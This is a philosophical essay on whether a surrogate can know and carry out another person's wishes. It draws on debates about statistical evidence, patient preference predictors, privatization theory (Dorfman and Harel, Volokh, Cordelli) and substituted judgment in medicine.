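Cunningham defends Hornsby with the example of Gordon, who is at a party where a dozen glasses look like gin and tonic but only one contains it. By chance, he picks that one. His action fits the facts only by accident, which Cunningham thinks is a strong reason to doubt that he drinks because the glass contains gin and tonic. Cunningham also argues that Locke's condition excludes too much if it means the fact must explain the belief. Suppose a man packs his suitcase because he has a flight tomorrow. He believes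 he has a flight because he remembers booking it, and tomorrow's flight does not explain that memory.

This objection matters for surrogates who rely on past choices. Ines's wish to accept tonight's offer cannot explain her responses to earlier ones. If Tom's belief had to come from that wish itself, learning from her record could never be enough. It seems better to allow an indirect connection, such as a lasting dislike of being a landlord that explains both her earlier acceptances and her wish tonight. The case of the ten letters remains difficult. But Hornsby and Locke agree about the forgery, because Tom does not know what Ines wants and her wish does not explain his belief.

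### Knowing without asking

A belief can be unconfirmed and still be knowledge. People would ordinarily say that a man packing for tomorrow's flight knows when he is flying, even though he has not called the airline to check. If Ines has accepted every offer at this price for years, for reasons that Tom understands and that still hold, he may know without asking her that she wants to accept this one too.

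Someone can also receive confirmation without gaining knowledge. Suppose fraudsters have been imitating Ines's voice, and Tom gets ten calls in one evening, only one of them from her. He believes that one because its line is the clearest. She has confirmed what she wants, but he probably does not know that she has.

| | Tom knows what Ines wants | Tom does not know |
|---|---|---|
| She has confirmed it | She tells him on the phone, and he recognizes her | He picks out her real call by luck |
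| She has not confirmed it | He infers it from a long and consistent record | He relies on a hunch or the forged letter |

It is harder to say how good the record has to be. Ines has usually accepted such offers, but she could still refuse one in four, and then Tom would not know what she wanted tonight. The stakes also seem to matter. *Knowledge and Action* discusses someone who considers putting off a visit to the bank from Friday to Saturday. If a great deal depends on getting there before Monday, people tend to say he should not wait, because he does not know the bank will be open on Saturday. By the same standard, Tom might know from Ines's record which milk she wants, but need a better record before he could say he knew she wanted to sell her home.

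### Statistics about a crowd

When Tom has only a survey, he may know exactly what proportion of owners would accept, but he has learned nothing about Ines except that she is an owner. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such evidence can justify a conclusion about one person. Their standard example is the gatecrasher. Suppose a music venue sells seats but issues no tickets, and one evening somebody leaves the gate open. Of the 1,000 people inside, only 100 have paid. The venue picks a man from the audience and sues him for the price of a seat. There is a 90% chance that he did not pay, and the venue has no other evidence against him. In a civil case, the venue normally needs to show only that its claim is more probable than not, yet most people think the venue should lose.

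A low probability cannot explain this reaction. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. The chance of error is the same in both cases, but courts readily rely on the witness and typically do not rely on the company's share of the buses alone.

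Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in question. Thomson imagines that a taxi has caused an accident in a town where Red Cab operates six out of ten taxis. The connection can take several forms:

- The fact may explain the evidence. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked red to him.
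- The evidence may explain the fact. If Red Cab gave its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain why one of them drove dangerously.
- Something else may explain both. If a drunk driver crashed a red taxi a few streets away shortly afterwards, his drunkenness could explain both crashes.

The company's share of the town's taxis has no such connection with the accident, but other statistics can have one. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, this may suggest that the firm discriminates, which would also explain why it turned down a particular applicant.

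According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson thinks individualized evidence is valuable because it provides a sort of guarantee that a correct verdict is not correct just by luck. Thomson denies that its value comes from making a claim more probable, since a witness can be less reliable than a good statistic. The concern with luck is close to Hornsby's worry about Edmund. If the survey leads Tom to the right answer about Ines, nothing about her helped produce it.

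### Whether the belief would have changed

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference without mentioning causes. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but you have not heard the result. Even if you have lost, you do not know it. Now suppose your ticket had a better chance, but you have looked up the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours are not there. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you have won is again one in a million, but now you do seem to know that you have lost.

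If you had won the lottery, the odds would still have led you to believe that you had lost, but the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. A belief about Ines that rests only on the survey is insensitive, because if she were one of the 20% who would refuse, the survey figure would still be 80%. Tom's belief in the forged-letter case is insensitive for a similar reason.

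Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers counterexamples to both accounts and argues that both imply that a court can never convict an innocent person without being at fault. If the defendant is innocent, his guilt cannot have caused the evidence, yet the court believes he is guilty, so the evidence fails both tests however careful the court was. A surrogate who had to satisfy either test would likewise be at fault for every mistake, which would be unfair to him if Ines had changed her mind an hour earlier.

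Sensitivity may also be too strict as a condition on knowledge. If the airline had cancelled tomorrow's flight a minute ago, the man with the suitcase would still have believed he was flying. Enoch and colleagues claim only that something close to sensitivity matters, not that all knowledge is sensitive. Pardo argues that courts should instead care about safety, which requires roughly that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre reply in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) that their account can deal with the counterexamples, and they question the value of safety.

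They also doubt that courts should care about such properties for their own sake. A court that gave up some accuracy to gain knowledge would make more mistakes, and the people harmed would have good reason to complain. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* discusses this worry under the name "knowledge-fetishism". Enoch and colleagues defend the law's suspicion of statistics by appealing to incentives. If a court would make everyone in the audience pay, including those who had already paid, nobody would gain anything by buying a seat.

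A similar practical argument applies to surrogates. Ines cannot influence a surrogate like Petra, who simply follows the survey, but if Tom follows Ines's record or her letters, she can influence him by choosing differently or writing to him. As long as she has some idea of what he relies on, she has a reason to prefer evidence that comes from her, even if she does not care whether he has knowledge.

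### Predicting what one patient wants

Sharadin applies the argument about statistics to surrogates in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018). A patient preference predictor is a statistical model that uses facts such as age, sex and education to estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. For example, if 90% of unmarried 34-year-old men with a degree prefer one treatment to another, the simplest predictor would assign a 90% probability to a particular man of this kind preferring it.

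To show what might be wrong with this, Sharadin describes a use of predictors that nobody recommends. In the example, you have signed an advance directive, a document stating which treatments you want if you can no longer decide, and it refuses palliative care in your present condition. The hospital gives you the care anyway, because 99.94% of people with your characteristics prefer it. You seem to have a serious complaint, but Sharadin argues that the complaint cannot simply be that you are not getting what you want, because people sometimes make mistakes about their own preferences. If the statistics are strong enough, the hospital is more likely to be right than your directive.

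Out of a million people like you, 999,400 want palliative care and 600 do not. Suppose they all fill in a directive, and one in a hundred states the opposite of what he wants. Then 9,994 people refuse the care by mistake and 594 refuse it correctly, so about 94% of those who refuse it actually want it. If only one in 10,000 makes this mistake, the figure falls to about 14%. The hospital therefore cannot justify its decision with the 99.94% alone. It also needs to know how often directives are wrong, which is much harder to find out.

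Sharadin considers two explanations of why the case seems troubling. One is that the hospital fails to respect your autonomy. Your preference comes from your values and choices, but the hospital treats it as if your age or sex determined it. The other is that the trouble is only apparent. Suppose a guest brings wine because he knows his host listens to National Public Radio (NPR), an American broadcaster, and has read that its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. If he says only "I know you listen to NPR", she may be offended, because he seems to think she has no better reason for liking wine. If he explains that he wanted to bring something she would like, she would be unreasonable to stay offended. He can use the correlation and still believe that she chose her tastes for herself.

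Sharadin is inclined towards the second explanation, but concludes only that anyone who worries about bare statistics in court should also worry about them at the bedside, and that a solution in one place should carry over to the other. The reply about the wine seems right on the limited point that using a statistic to predict someone's preference does not by itself insult her.

But the comparison with courts is less exact than Sharadin suggests. A court can dismiss a claim when the evidence is inadequate, and the law treats that as the proper result. A surrogate often has no neutral option. Doctors who withhold a treatment are also choosing for the patient, and if Tom ignores the survey, he still has to accept the offer or let it expire. So one can consistently refuse to make the gatecrasher pay because of a percentage alone and still let a surrogate use a percentage when there is no other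 evidence.

In the palliative care case, the hospital both relies on statistics and overrides your written directive, and either could explain your complaint. If you had left no directive and had no relatives, an objection to the doctors using statistics to choose your treatment would be much less natural. This suggests that your complaint is mainly about the directive.

### Comparing the evidence a surrogate might have

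Causal connection and sensitivity help to compare the kinds of proxy evidence that Tom might have about Ines:

| Evidence | Connection with her wish tonight | Would it differ if she wanted to keep the flat? | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poll of owners | None, unless the same conditions influence her and them | No | Opinion changes after the poll, or she leaves the group it covers |
| Choices by similar people | Shared circumstances may explain their choices and her wish | Only if she differs because those circumstances do | Her life and theirs grow apart |
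| Her own past choices | Lasting tastes and plans may explain both | Yes if she had long wanted to keep it, no if she changed her mind today | Her tastes or situation change, but the record does not |
| Values she has stated | They may be among her reasons for wanting to sell | Probably, if her wish depends on those values | She gives up a value, or something else comes to matter more |

If interest rates have risen since March, a researcher can poll a new sample of owners without finding Ines. But the new poll is no better at detecting a change in her alone. Evidence of what other owners chose has the advantage that they had to live with the results, while a poll may only ask what they would do. Tom still has to decide which owners are similar to Ines, because even the neighbour in the identical flat upstairs may be selling for a different reason, such as to pay for a divorce.

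Ines's past choices are usually better evidence than either, but they can mislead Tom without his noticing. The more often she has done something, the more confident he will be, even though she may have made most of those choices in circumstances that no longer apply. Ten acceptances from her years abroad may be weaker evidence than one refusal since she decided to come home. He should ask why she made each choice and whether the reason still holds.

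Stated values can guide him where there are no past choices to follow. If Ines has always said she never wants to be a landlord, he can use that to judge an offer unlike any she has had before. Values may also last longer than preferences about particular deals. But they are vague, and people do not always live by them. She may value independence, for instance, but it may be unclear whether a flat or the money would give her more of it.

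When the evidence conflicts, Tom should still take the poll into account, even though it is not about Ines. Thomson agrees that people reason badly when they ignore base rates, meaning how common something is in the whole group. But Tom should not substitute the poll for evidence about Ines that he already has or could easily get.

Accuracy may not be the only consideration. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin (2019) asks which facts about a patient a predictor should use. Religion seems a proper basis for a prediction about the end of someone's life, but a preference for American football over basketball does not, even if it predicts just as well. Sharadin suggests that people want others to base such decisions on facts central to who they are. This is plausible, but if the sports preference improves the prediction, leaving it out means that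 more patients get a treatment they did not want.

In another of Sharadin's examples, victims of domestic abuse are less likely to want palliative care because they falsely believe that their suffering matters less than other people's. Sharadin would keep this belief out of the prediction. That may well be right, but the predictor would then be estimating what these patients would want if they didn't hold this harmful belief, rather than what they actually want.

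People who agree on which facts to use may still disagree about how much weight to give each. One reasonable person might count a patient's ethnicity a third as much as her religion, and another might disagree. Their models could then recommend different treatments for the same patient. Sharadin proposes giving equal weight to all of these reasonable models. A surrogate who could not decide whether Ines's record or her stated values were the better guide could similarly give both equal weight. He would at least avoid choosing whichever gave the answer he preferred.

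### What asking adds to a high probability

Confirmation can be better than other evidence even when it leaves the surrogate no more confident. Let p be the probability, before Tom has any evidence about Ines herself, that she wants to accept. Let a be the chance that his evidence points to acceptance if she wants to accept, and b the chance that it does so if she does not. If the evidence points to acceptance, the probability that she wants to accept is

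pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a survey shows that 99% of owners would accept, and Tom learns nothing about Ines herself. Then p is 0.99 and a and b are both 1, so the result is 0.99. Now suppose there is no survey, and Tom thinks Ines is equally likely to accept or refuse. He phones her, but the line is so bad that he has a one in a hundred chance of mishearing her answer. If he hears a yes, p is 0.5, a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, and the result is again 0.99. But if Ines wants to keep the flat, Tom is certain to accept against her wishes if he relies on the survey, and has only a one in a hundred chance of doing so if he relies on the call.

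If Tom has the survey and then hears Ines say yes, the probability rises only from 99% to about 99.99%. The call is valuable mainly because she could have said no, and he would then probably have heard her. Her answer is also evidence partly caused by her wish, so if she says yes and he recognizes her voice, he can ordinarily know what she wants and accept the offer because she wants it.

Evidence other than Ines's answer to Tom can also come from her present wish. For example, he might overhear her telling her sister that she hopes to sell tonight. Her answer to him can also be wrong, because she may misunderstand the question, or say yes because she is tired and wants to get off the phone.

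But when Tom asks Ines directly, he can describe the actual offer, including that the buyer wants to move in within two weeks, which she could not have considered when she accepted earlier offers. She can ask what would happen to her furniture. She may not have had any preference about such a quick sale until he described it, and in that case he could not have worked out her preference from any earlier evidence.

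## The difference between carrying out a decision and matching it

Suppose a judge sentences a thief to six months in prison, but the thief escapes on the way there. A man he once robbed, who has heard nothing about the trial, catches him and locks him in a cellar for exactly six months. The thief has lost as much time as the judge intended, but he has not served his sentence, because his captor matched the judge's decision without carrying it out.

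In *The Case Against Privatization*, an article about private prisons and mercenaries, the legal scholars Dorfman and Harel (2012) draw this distinction even for people who know exactly what the state has ordered. They accept that private individuals can act in conformity with the state's orders, but argue that such conduct does not count as executing the orders and is not attributable to the state. Tom seems to be in a weaker position than a private prison guard, since Ines has given him no order about tonight's offer. It is therefore hard to see how correctly guessing her wish could count as carrying out her decision.

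### From convergence to deference

Harel had defended an earlier version of the argument, partly with Ariel Porat. Volokh (2012), in *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction*, sets out that version before criticizing it. Harel holds that if the state asks a passer-by to punish a convict, the passer-by may not simply trust the court. He must judge for himself whether the convict deserves the punishment, and once he has done so, inflicting it is at least partly his own private act. A prison guard has to consider whether his job is morally acceptable, but after taking it he may rely on the state's judgment within the limits of his office.

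Harel and Porat come close to describing a correct guess when they contrast executing a sanction that the state has determined with inflicting "merely a sanction whose severity happens to converge with the state's decision". Only public officials, or others with a suitable formal tie to the state, can execute the state's sanction. So a private citizen who concluded that the thief deserved six months, and locked him up for six months, would not be executing the sentence, however good his reasoning. But unlike Tom, who has formed a view about what Ines wants, this citizen has formed a view about what the thief deserves. The contrast leaves open the case of someone who sets out to discover the principal's own view and gets it right.

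Dorfman and Harel's fuller argument comes nearer to an answer. It has three premises:

1. An agent acts in a principal's name only if he defers to her judgment, which means acting on it because it is hers, even where his own differs.
2. He can defer to her only if he has access to her point of view on the questions his task raises, and is ready for her to correct him.
3. An agent who relies on his own independent judgment is not deferring, even if he reaches the result she would have reached.

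An agent who gets the right result by his own judgment has not acted in her name. In Dorfman and Harel's terms, he shows "fidelity by reason" but lacks "fidelity by deference".

They support the first premise with acts that are worth doing only if the right party does them. On their view, punishment condemns a crime, and the condemnation has to come from someone in a position to condemn. Someone who thinks punishment only deters or reforms criminals can reject this. War is their other main example. They think a soldier who kills because he personally judges it just is acting in his own name, even if the state employs him.

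The second premise starts from the vagueness of orders. No minister can tell a prison guard in advance how to deal with every quarrel over a telephone. The guard cannot look up the state's opinion either, because "there is no such ready-made perspective lying out there". Officials have to work it out together, in what Dorfman and Harel call a community of practice, and politicians must be able to join in and change its course. They need not do so often, as long as they have the legal power to direct the guard and are willing to use it when dissatisfied. A guard could therefore spend his whole career without hearing from a minister and still be deferring. A contractor who does what the minister wants only because he hopes for another contract is not deferring, even if he does it reliably.

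This makes the third premise less strict than it first appears. The guard may use his judgment to work out what deference requires, and nobody has to confirm each of his decisions. But he may not substitute his own view of the best outcome for the state's. The premise clearly excludes Tom if he accepts the offer because he likes the price, though less clearly if he accepts it because he thinks Ines would.

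### Acting in someone's name

In *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), Dorfman and Harel build a theory of political authority on the difference between acting for people and acting in their name. The book's first chapter, *A Public Conception of Political Authority*, argues that an authority can be tyrannical even if its laws are reasonable, its procedures are fair and the people it governs consent to it. A legitimate authority's decisions must also reflect the perspective of the people it represents, a requirement Dorfman and Harel call perspectivism, and be attributable to those people.

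Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, quotes their account of both. A representative defers to someone by letting her judgments, her worldview or her essential features control his deliberation. His way of making decisions must also be able to identify her point of view accurately. If a decision is attributable to her, others can hold her accountable as if she had made it. They may not blame or prosecute her, but she has to take some responsibility and cannot be indifferent. For example, if Tom's acceptance is attributable to Ines and the buyer gives up another flat because of it, she cannot treat the buyer's trouble as none of her concern.

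The book's fifth chapter, *Against Privatization as Such* (2024), extends this to shared responsibility among citizens. Dorfman and Harel argue that if officials commit an injustice, citizens have an additional reason to protest because the officials acted in their name. Volokh asks why this additional reason matters, since citizens should oppose injustice whoever commits it. One answer is that the additional reason can create different duties. Someone who sees a stranger break a window may have a reason to stop him, but if her agent breaks it while working for her, she may also owe the owner a new window.

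Perspectivism seems to favour a surrogate who guesses well. If Tom committed himself to seeing the sale as Ines sees it and studied her record carefully, only relying on something like a hunch or a forged letter would disqualify him. According to Volokh, Dorfman and Harel do not think that representation necessarily requires actual consent. But their theory is about authorities that already govern people, and a friend would first need the power that only authorization can give him. If the theory applied to private life, Tom could act in Ines's name without a mandate, and a sale she had asked nobody to make could count as hers, which is hard to accept.

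Reflecting someone's perspective also differs from giving her what she wants at the moment. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that a representative should not follow people's "brute" preferences and may have to interpret them, partly because people have an interest in seeing their own values applied consistently. An official might protect a speaker whom most citizens would like to silence, because those citizens also believe in free speech. This makes sense for laws, but it would be dangerous in a friend. Suppose Ines has always said that family homes should stay in the family, and tonight she wants to sell hers. If Tom refused the offer out of loyalty to her principles, he would be acting on what she would want if she were more consistent, instead of what she wants now.

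### Algorithms in place of officials

Dorfman and Harel apply their theory to computers in the book's seventh chapter, *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). They argue that decisions made by AI algorithms cannot count as made in the public's name, and that using such algorithms widely would undermine citizens' authorship of what public institutions do. On their account, public decisions must meet conditions of transparency, challengeability and "particitability", which presumably means that people can take part in making them. They hold that algorithms often fail to meet these conditions fully or at all, and that the cause is structural, not temporary.

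None of the three conditions is about accuracy. Suppose a city trains a system on its housing officers' past decisions, and it gives every applicant exactly the answer an officer would have given, just as the man with the cellar matched the judge's decisions. The system still fails the conditions if applicants cannot find out why it refused them or challenge the refusal.

The conditions do not exclude every algorithm. The city could publish a simple points formula, debate it in the council, and let applicants appeal to a panel. That arrangement might meet all three conditions better than an officer who never explains himself. Dorfman and Harel could reply that the council and the panel would be making the decisions, and the computer would only be adding up points. This reply seems good, but it narrows their claim to systems whose decisions nobody can explain, debate or overturn.

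### Whether a contract could supply the missing deference

Volokh makes a similar objection to Dorfman and Harel's case against private firms. In an example from Volokh's earlier article, a state hires a company called Acme Execution Corp. to carry out death sentences. Under the contract, the state chooses whom the company executes and when, approves the drugs in advance, and can stop an execution with a call from the governor's office. Acme has shareholders and tries to make a profit, so most people would call this privatization. But its staff could form a community of practice, and politicians could direct them, so Acme seems to be public by Dorfman and Harel's criteria.

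Dorfman and Harel allow for such cases but call them "fantastic", because a firm would have to give up the private purposes for which it exists. Volokh answers that firms often accept burdensome conditions if they are paid enough. A government could insist on a right to intervene in everything the firm does and to end the contract without paying damages. A firm that signed would still be serving its private purposes, because it would expect to make money. On this view, Dorfman and Harel's argument is against certain ways of organizing work, and a better contract could meet it.

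Dorfman and Harel's position is harder to defend because of how they classify independent agencies. They regard the members of an independent election commission as public officials, although politicians cannot tell them how to draw the districts. They explain that the commission has only a mandate, which the political community may revoke if the commission serves the general interest badly, while a contractor has a right to act as it likes within its contract. Volokh points out that the government has to change the law to overrule such an agency, whereas it can wait for a contract to expire, or break it and pay damages. The agency may therefore be better protected against correction than the contractor.

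I think Dorfman and Harel's best reply is to give up the claim that private firms cannot carry out the state's decisions, but keep the distinction between carrying out a decision and matching it. Volokh's contract meets their objection only because it gives the state a right to direct the firm, so a contract that paid for results and left everything else to the firm would not meet it.

Volokh also doubts that a legal right to direct someone matters much. The 2012 article quotes the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who say that an employer can only fire or sue a worker, just as a shopper can stop buying from her grocer or sue him. Only the threat of dismissal could have stopped a public prison guard who beats an inmate, and a private guard's firm faces the similar threat of losing its contract. But these threats explain why people comply, not what they owe. A grocer who doesn't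 stock figs hasn't disobeyed the customer who goes elsewhere, but his assistant disobeys him if she refuses his order to put figs out. Only the assistant is under someone's direction, though both could lose money.

Volokh also objects that hardly anyone defers in the required sense. A soldier with doubts about a war may ask himself at every order whether it is bad enough to make him quit. Dorfman and Harel accept that officials should sometimes refuse to obey, as under the Nazis. A conscientious official must therefore check every order, and Volokh concludes that when he obeys one, his action reflects his own judgment that the order is acceptable.

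This objection seems weaker. A waiter who would refuse to serve a dish he knew was poisoned still brings a customer soup instead of fish because she ordered soup. His own judgment explains only why he did not refuse. Deference requires only that the principal's judgment settle the choice among the things the agent is willing to do.

In a later review, Volokh goes further and doubts that one person can act in another's name at all, in Dorfman and Harel's sense. If a friend buys Volokh a present and honestly tries to choose what Volokh would like, the friend may still choose wrongly. Volokh would not claim to be a genuine author of the choice unless it was exactly the one Volokh would have made. On this view, the law holds people responsible for their agents because doing so gives them better incentives or compensates victims.

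But a perfect match with what someone wants does not seem to make an act hers either. If a friend gives a woman exactly the scarf she would have picked, she will be delighted, but she has not bought it. She would have bought a scarf if she had handed him her bank card and asked him to choose one for her, even if she disliked his choice. As with the flat, the purchase would be hers because she asked him to make it.

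### Acting for the wrong reasons

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli also opposes much privatization, but without relying on deference. Cordelli, in *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, sets three conditions on an agent who exercises a democratic government's power:

- Authorization: the government has validly authorized the agent to exercise the power.
- Domain: what the agent does falls within the scope of that authorization.
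- Representation: the agent exercises the power in the government's name.

The first two apply to private agents like Tom as well. The representation condition is harder to state. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein holds that it is enough for an authorized official's outward conduct to stay within his mandate, whatever his attitude. Cordelli tests this view on agents who do what their mandates require for various reasons:

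| Agents | What they do | Why they do it | Do they act in the principal's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt lawmakers | They pass a law creating 1,000 jobs, as voters had asked | Donors have promised them benefits for an identical law | No |
| A foreign spy in a government job | She does everything the job requires | She does not want anyone to discover her | No |
| An alienated official | She complies with her mandate | She wants her pay | Yes |
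| Managers at WorkOpts, a welfare contractor | They serve 1,200 people and find jobs for 10% of them | They have to meet the contract and also make an 8% profit | No |

The lawmakers did not intend to keep their promise to the voters, so their law matches the mandate by coincidence. Cordelli requires an agent to act intentionally, and for reasons that the authorization does not positively exclude. This is because requiring agents only to aim at what the principal wants them to do would not rule out the spy, who does aim at it, while requiring them to share the principal's reasons for giving the mandate would disqualify everyone who works only for the money.

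WorkOpts fails to act in the government's name because of how its managers reached their targets. They cut the time that caseworkers spent on each person and concentrated on people who could easily find work. They met the targets, but nobody the contract classed as hard to place got a job. Cordelli argues that the profit target determined how the managers read the contract, though it was not a valid reason for them to act on as the government's agents. A lawyer who limits her hours because she loves tennis can still defend a client in his name, but not if she chooses his defence to protect her firm's reputation.

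Volokh again replies that a contract could forbid such profit targets. Cordelli also argues that the government could not permit them even if it wanted to, because a state has no right to coerce its citizens for private purposes and so has no such right to pass on. This argument does not apply to private life, where Ines may let Tom keep whatever he gets above a certain price. Her mandate then allows him to act out of greed.

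Under Cordelli's conditions, Tom can act in Ines's name without confirming anything. In the base case he has her authorization, he stays within it, and nothing in it excludes relying on her record. In *The Privatized State* (2020), Cordelli even allows a principal's later review or ratification to establish that an act fell within the authorization's domain. But if Tom accepted the offer only because a removal firm had promised him a commission, he would not be acting in Ines's name, even though he has a mandate and she wants to sell. That reasonably describes how he has treated her, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whether she has sold the flat, because the buyer cannot inspect his motives.

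### Whether Tom defers to Ines or to himself

Suppose Tom thinks the offer is too low and would refuse it if the flat were his, but he accepts because he is sure that Ines would. He has set aside his own view on whether to sell in favour of hers, but he relies entirely on himself to judge what her view is. In the base case he has no choice, because he cannot reach her. When he could phone her and does not, he puts his own opinion of what she wants ahead of hers. It would be odd to call that deferring to her, even though his opinion is correct.

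Tom may also be deferring to Ines less than he believes. If his guesses about what she wants always match what he would have advised, he may be attributing his own views to her. Or they may think alike, but he can find out only by looking at occasions when they disagreed. A surrogate has better grounds for saying that he follows the principal's judgment if he has sometimes acted against his own advice because he expected her to reject it.

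Ines has made no judgment about tonight's offer, so Tom can only predict the one she would make. The prison guard is in a similar position when he deals with a quarrel that no minister has considered, and Dorfman and Harel think he can defer to the state. They doubt that an outsider can, because the state has no ready-made perspective for him to consult. Ines does have a perspective on matters she has thought about, so it is easier to defer to her from a distance than to a state. Their argument applies again when something comes up that she hasn't considered, such as the buyer's wish to move in within two weeks.

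Suppose Tom would have torn up the acceptance if Ines had told him to. She said nothing, because she did not know about the offer. Dorfman and Harel do not require politicians to intervene often, so her silence alone does not show that he failed to defer. But her power to correct him differs from case to case. In the base case, she has the right to direct him but no chance to use it tonight. In the no-mandate case, he would stop if she objected, but so would any considerate stranger, and stopping would not make the stranger her representative.

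The reachable case is the most awkward because Tom is willing to hear a no but has not told Ines that there is anything to refuse. He is like a landlord who sincerely intends to make any repair his tenants ask for but has never given them his phone number, so their roof keeps leaking.

Tom could fix this without asking Ines for a yes. He could text her at nine o'clock to say that he will accept the offer at eleven unless she objects. If she reads the message and doesn't object, she has let him go ahead, and the outcome is under her control. If her phone is off, he can infer nothing from her silence and is still relying on his guess, even though he sent the message.

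Asking may also matter beyond a single sale. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Gardner objected that Dorfman and Harel framed the debate too narrowly, because someone who cares only about consequences can consider how a series of privatizations affects democratic oversight, as well as whether a public or a private body performs one service better. Similarly, a friend who never asks may guess right every time for a year, while Ines gets out of the habit of telling him what she thinks and he stops noticing that her views are changing.

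Even so, Tom does not have to defer to Ines for the sale to be hers, since her mandate may leave the decision to him. If he accepts because he thinks the price is good, he shows only fidelity by reason, and she has still sold her flat. Dorfman and Harel's first premise is more convincing for acts meant to express what the principal herself thinks or feels, as they believe punishment does. Suppose a colleague of Ines's loses her husband, and Tom sends her a condolence letter in Ines's name, worded exactly as Ines would have worded it. If the colleague found out that Ines knew nothing about the letter, she would feel that Ines had not written to her. A buyer who found out that Ines had left the whole sale to Tom would only want to know whether the contract was valid.

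## Deciding for patients who cannot be asked

In every version of the flat sale, Tom could have asked Ines the next morning. Suppose instead that she has had a severe stroke. She is unconscious and on a ventilator, and she may never be able to say what she wants. Her doctors need to know whether to keep the ventilator running.

In such cases, doctors and families usually try three rules in turn. If the patient left an advance directive that covers the situation, they follow it. If she did not, the surrogate should make the decision she would have made if she were competent, meaning able to understand and weigh the options. This rule is called substituted judgment. If nobody can tell what she would have decided, the surrogate does what is best for her. Most patients have no directive, so the second rule is especially important. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a question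 about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way. Even a surrogate who was certain what the patient would have decided would still need a reason to accept the moral claim.

The rule was first applied to money. According to Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, relatives of someone whom nineteenth-century law called a lunatic sometimes asked a court for a share of his surplus income. The court could grant it on the ground that he would have given it to them if he had been of sound mind. In the Whitbread case of 1816, as *Managing mental incapacity in the 20th century* describes it, the court paid little attention to the man himself and asked what a reasonable person would probably decide. Courts later applied the rule to people who had never been competent, and then to organ donation, sterilization and medical treatment.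 English law now gives priority to the person's best interests, with some elements of substituted judgment.

Defenders of substituted judgment usually argue that it extends the patient's autonomy. A competent patient has the right to accept or refuse treatment, and when she can no longer exercise it, her surrogate can do so for her by choosing as she would have chosen. Broström compares the rule, understood this way, to a prosthesis. If the defence works, a correct guess about Ines's treatment lets her go on governing her own life, which a correct guess about her flat could not do.

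### Which patient the surrogate should imagine

In *What the patient would have decided*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) object that the rule gives surrogates little or no guidance. It does not specify how competent the imagined patient is, what she believes and values, or in what circumstances she decides, and different assumptions about these can lead to different decisions.

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* illustrates the problem through the case of Phil, a retired philosopher who cared most about intellectual inquiry and his family's happiness. Late in life he began to have panic attacks and to avoid even minor decisions. A stroke has left him permanently unconscious on a respirator, and his eldest daughter has to decide whether to turn it off.

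| Which Phil should she imagine? | What he would probably decide | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Phil shortly before the stroke | He would find the decision too frightening, so the respirator would stay on | His judgment was already worse than it had been |
| Phil at the height of his powers | To stop the respirator | He was then a much younger man in a different situation |
| Phil as he characteristically was | Probably to stop it | Some people are characteristically depressed or indecisive |
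| Phil fully informed and perfectly calm | Probably to stop it | No such Phil ever existed |

The objection does not affect every patient. Someone who has refused blood transfusions on religious grounds for forty years would presumably refuse one in all four rows. The objection matters when the rows differ, and the surrogate then needs a reason to prefer one of them.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) discuss a patient who always refused intravenous drugs because of a morbid fear of needles. They think his doctors should not withhold the drugs now that he is incapacitated, because he refused out of fear and not because of his deeper values. This comes close to asking what he would choose under the most favourable conditions. It is humane, but it does not fit well with the defence from autonomy, because competent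 patients often decide while they are frightened and doctors normally have to accept those decisions. A surrogate who imagines the patient as braver than he was gives him less say than he would have had if he had been awake.

### Hypothetical consent and actual consent

Hypothetical consent is consent that a person did not give but would have given if asked. In *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, Broström and Johansson (2007) examine the reasons for letting competent people make their own decisions, and argue that none of them clearly supports following a decision the person would have made but did not.

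Some of the reasons for letting people make their own decisions don't apply here. It can feel good to be in charge of one's life, but an unconscious patient feels nothing. A patient with dementia may have strong feelings, but they are likely to depend on what she wants now, not on what she would want if she were competent. People learn to choose by making choices, which is partly why parents let children make them, but a patient doesn't learn this from a surrogate's decision. People are also responsible for the decisions they make, but nobody becomes responsible for a decision just because she would have made it.

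A more promising reason is that people tend to know best what suits them, but this is mainly a reason to ask them. If Ines were fully informed, she might know exactly which treatment would be good for her. Tom cannot ask this hypothetical Ines, and he may find it as hard to work out her answer as to work out what would be best for her.

Deciding for oneself might also be valuable in its own right. Broström and Johansson reply that a hypothetical decision may not have the value of a real one, just as singing in tune can be lovely while singing almost in tune is often unbearable. They point out that if a doctor treated a competent patient as she would have chosen, but without asking her, most people would call this paternalism rather than a slightly weaker form of respect for her autonomy. The philosopher Stephen Darwall bases respect for people's choices on their authority to make demands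 on one another, but an unconscious patient is not making any demands.

The argument about paternalism is less decisive than it looks, because the doctor ignores someone who could have answered, and the wrong may consist entirely in his failure to ask. If so, doing what the patient wants could have the same modest value whether or not she is awake. But Broström and Johansson claim only that those who base substituted judgment on autonomy have to show that the same value is involved in both cases, and they seem right that few have tried.

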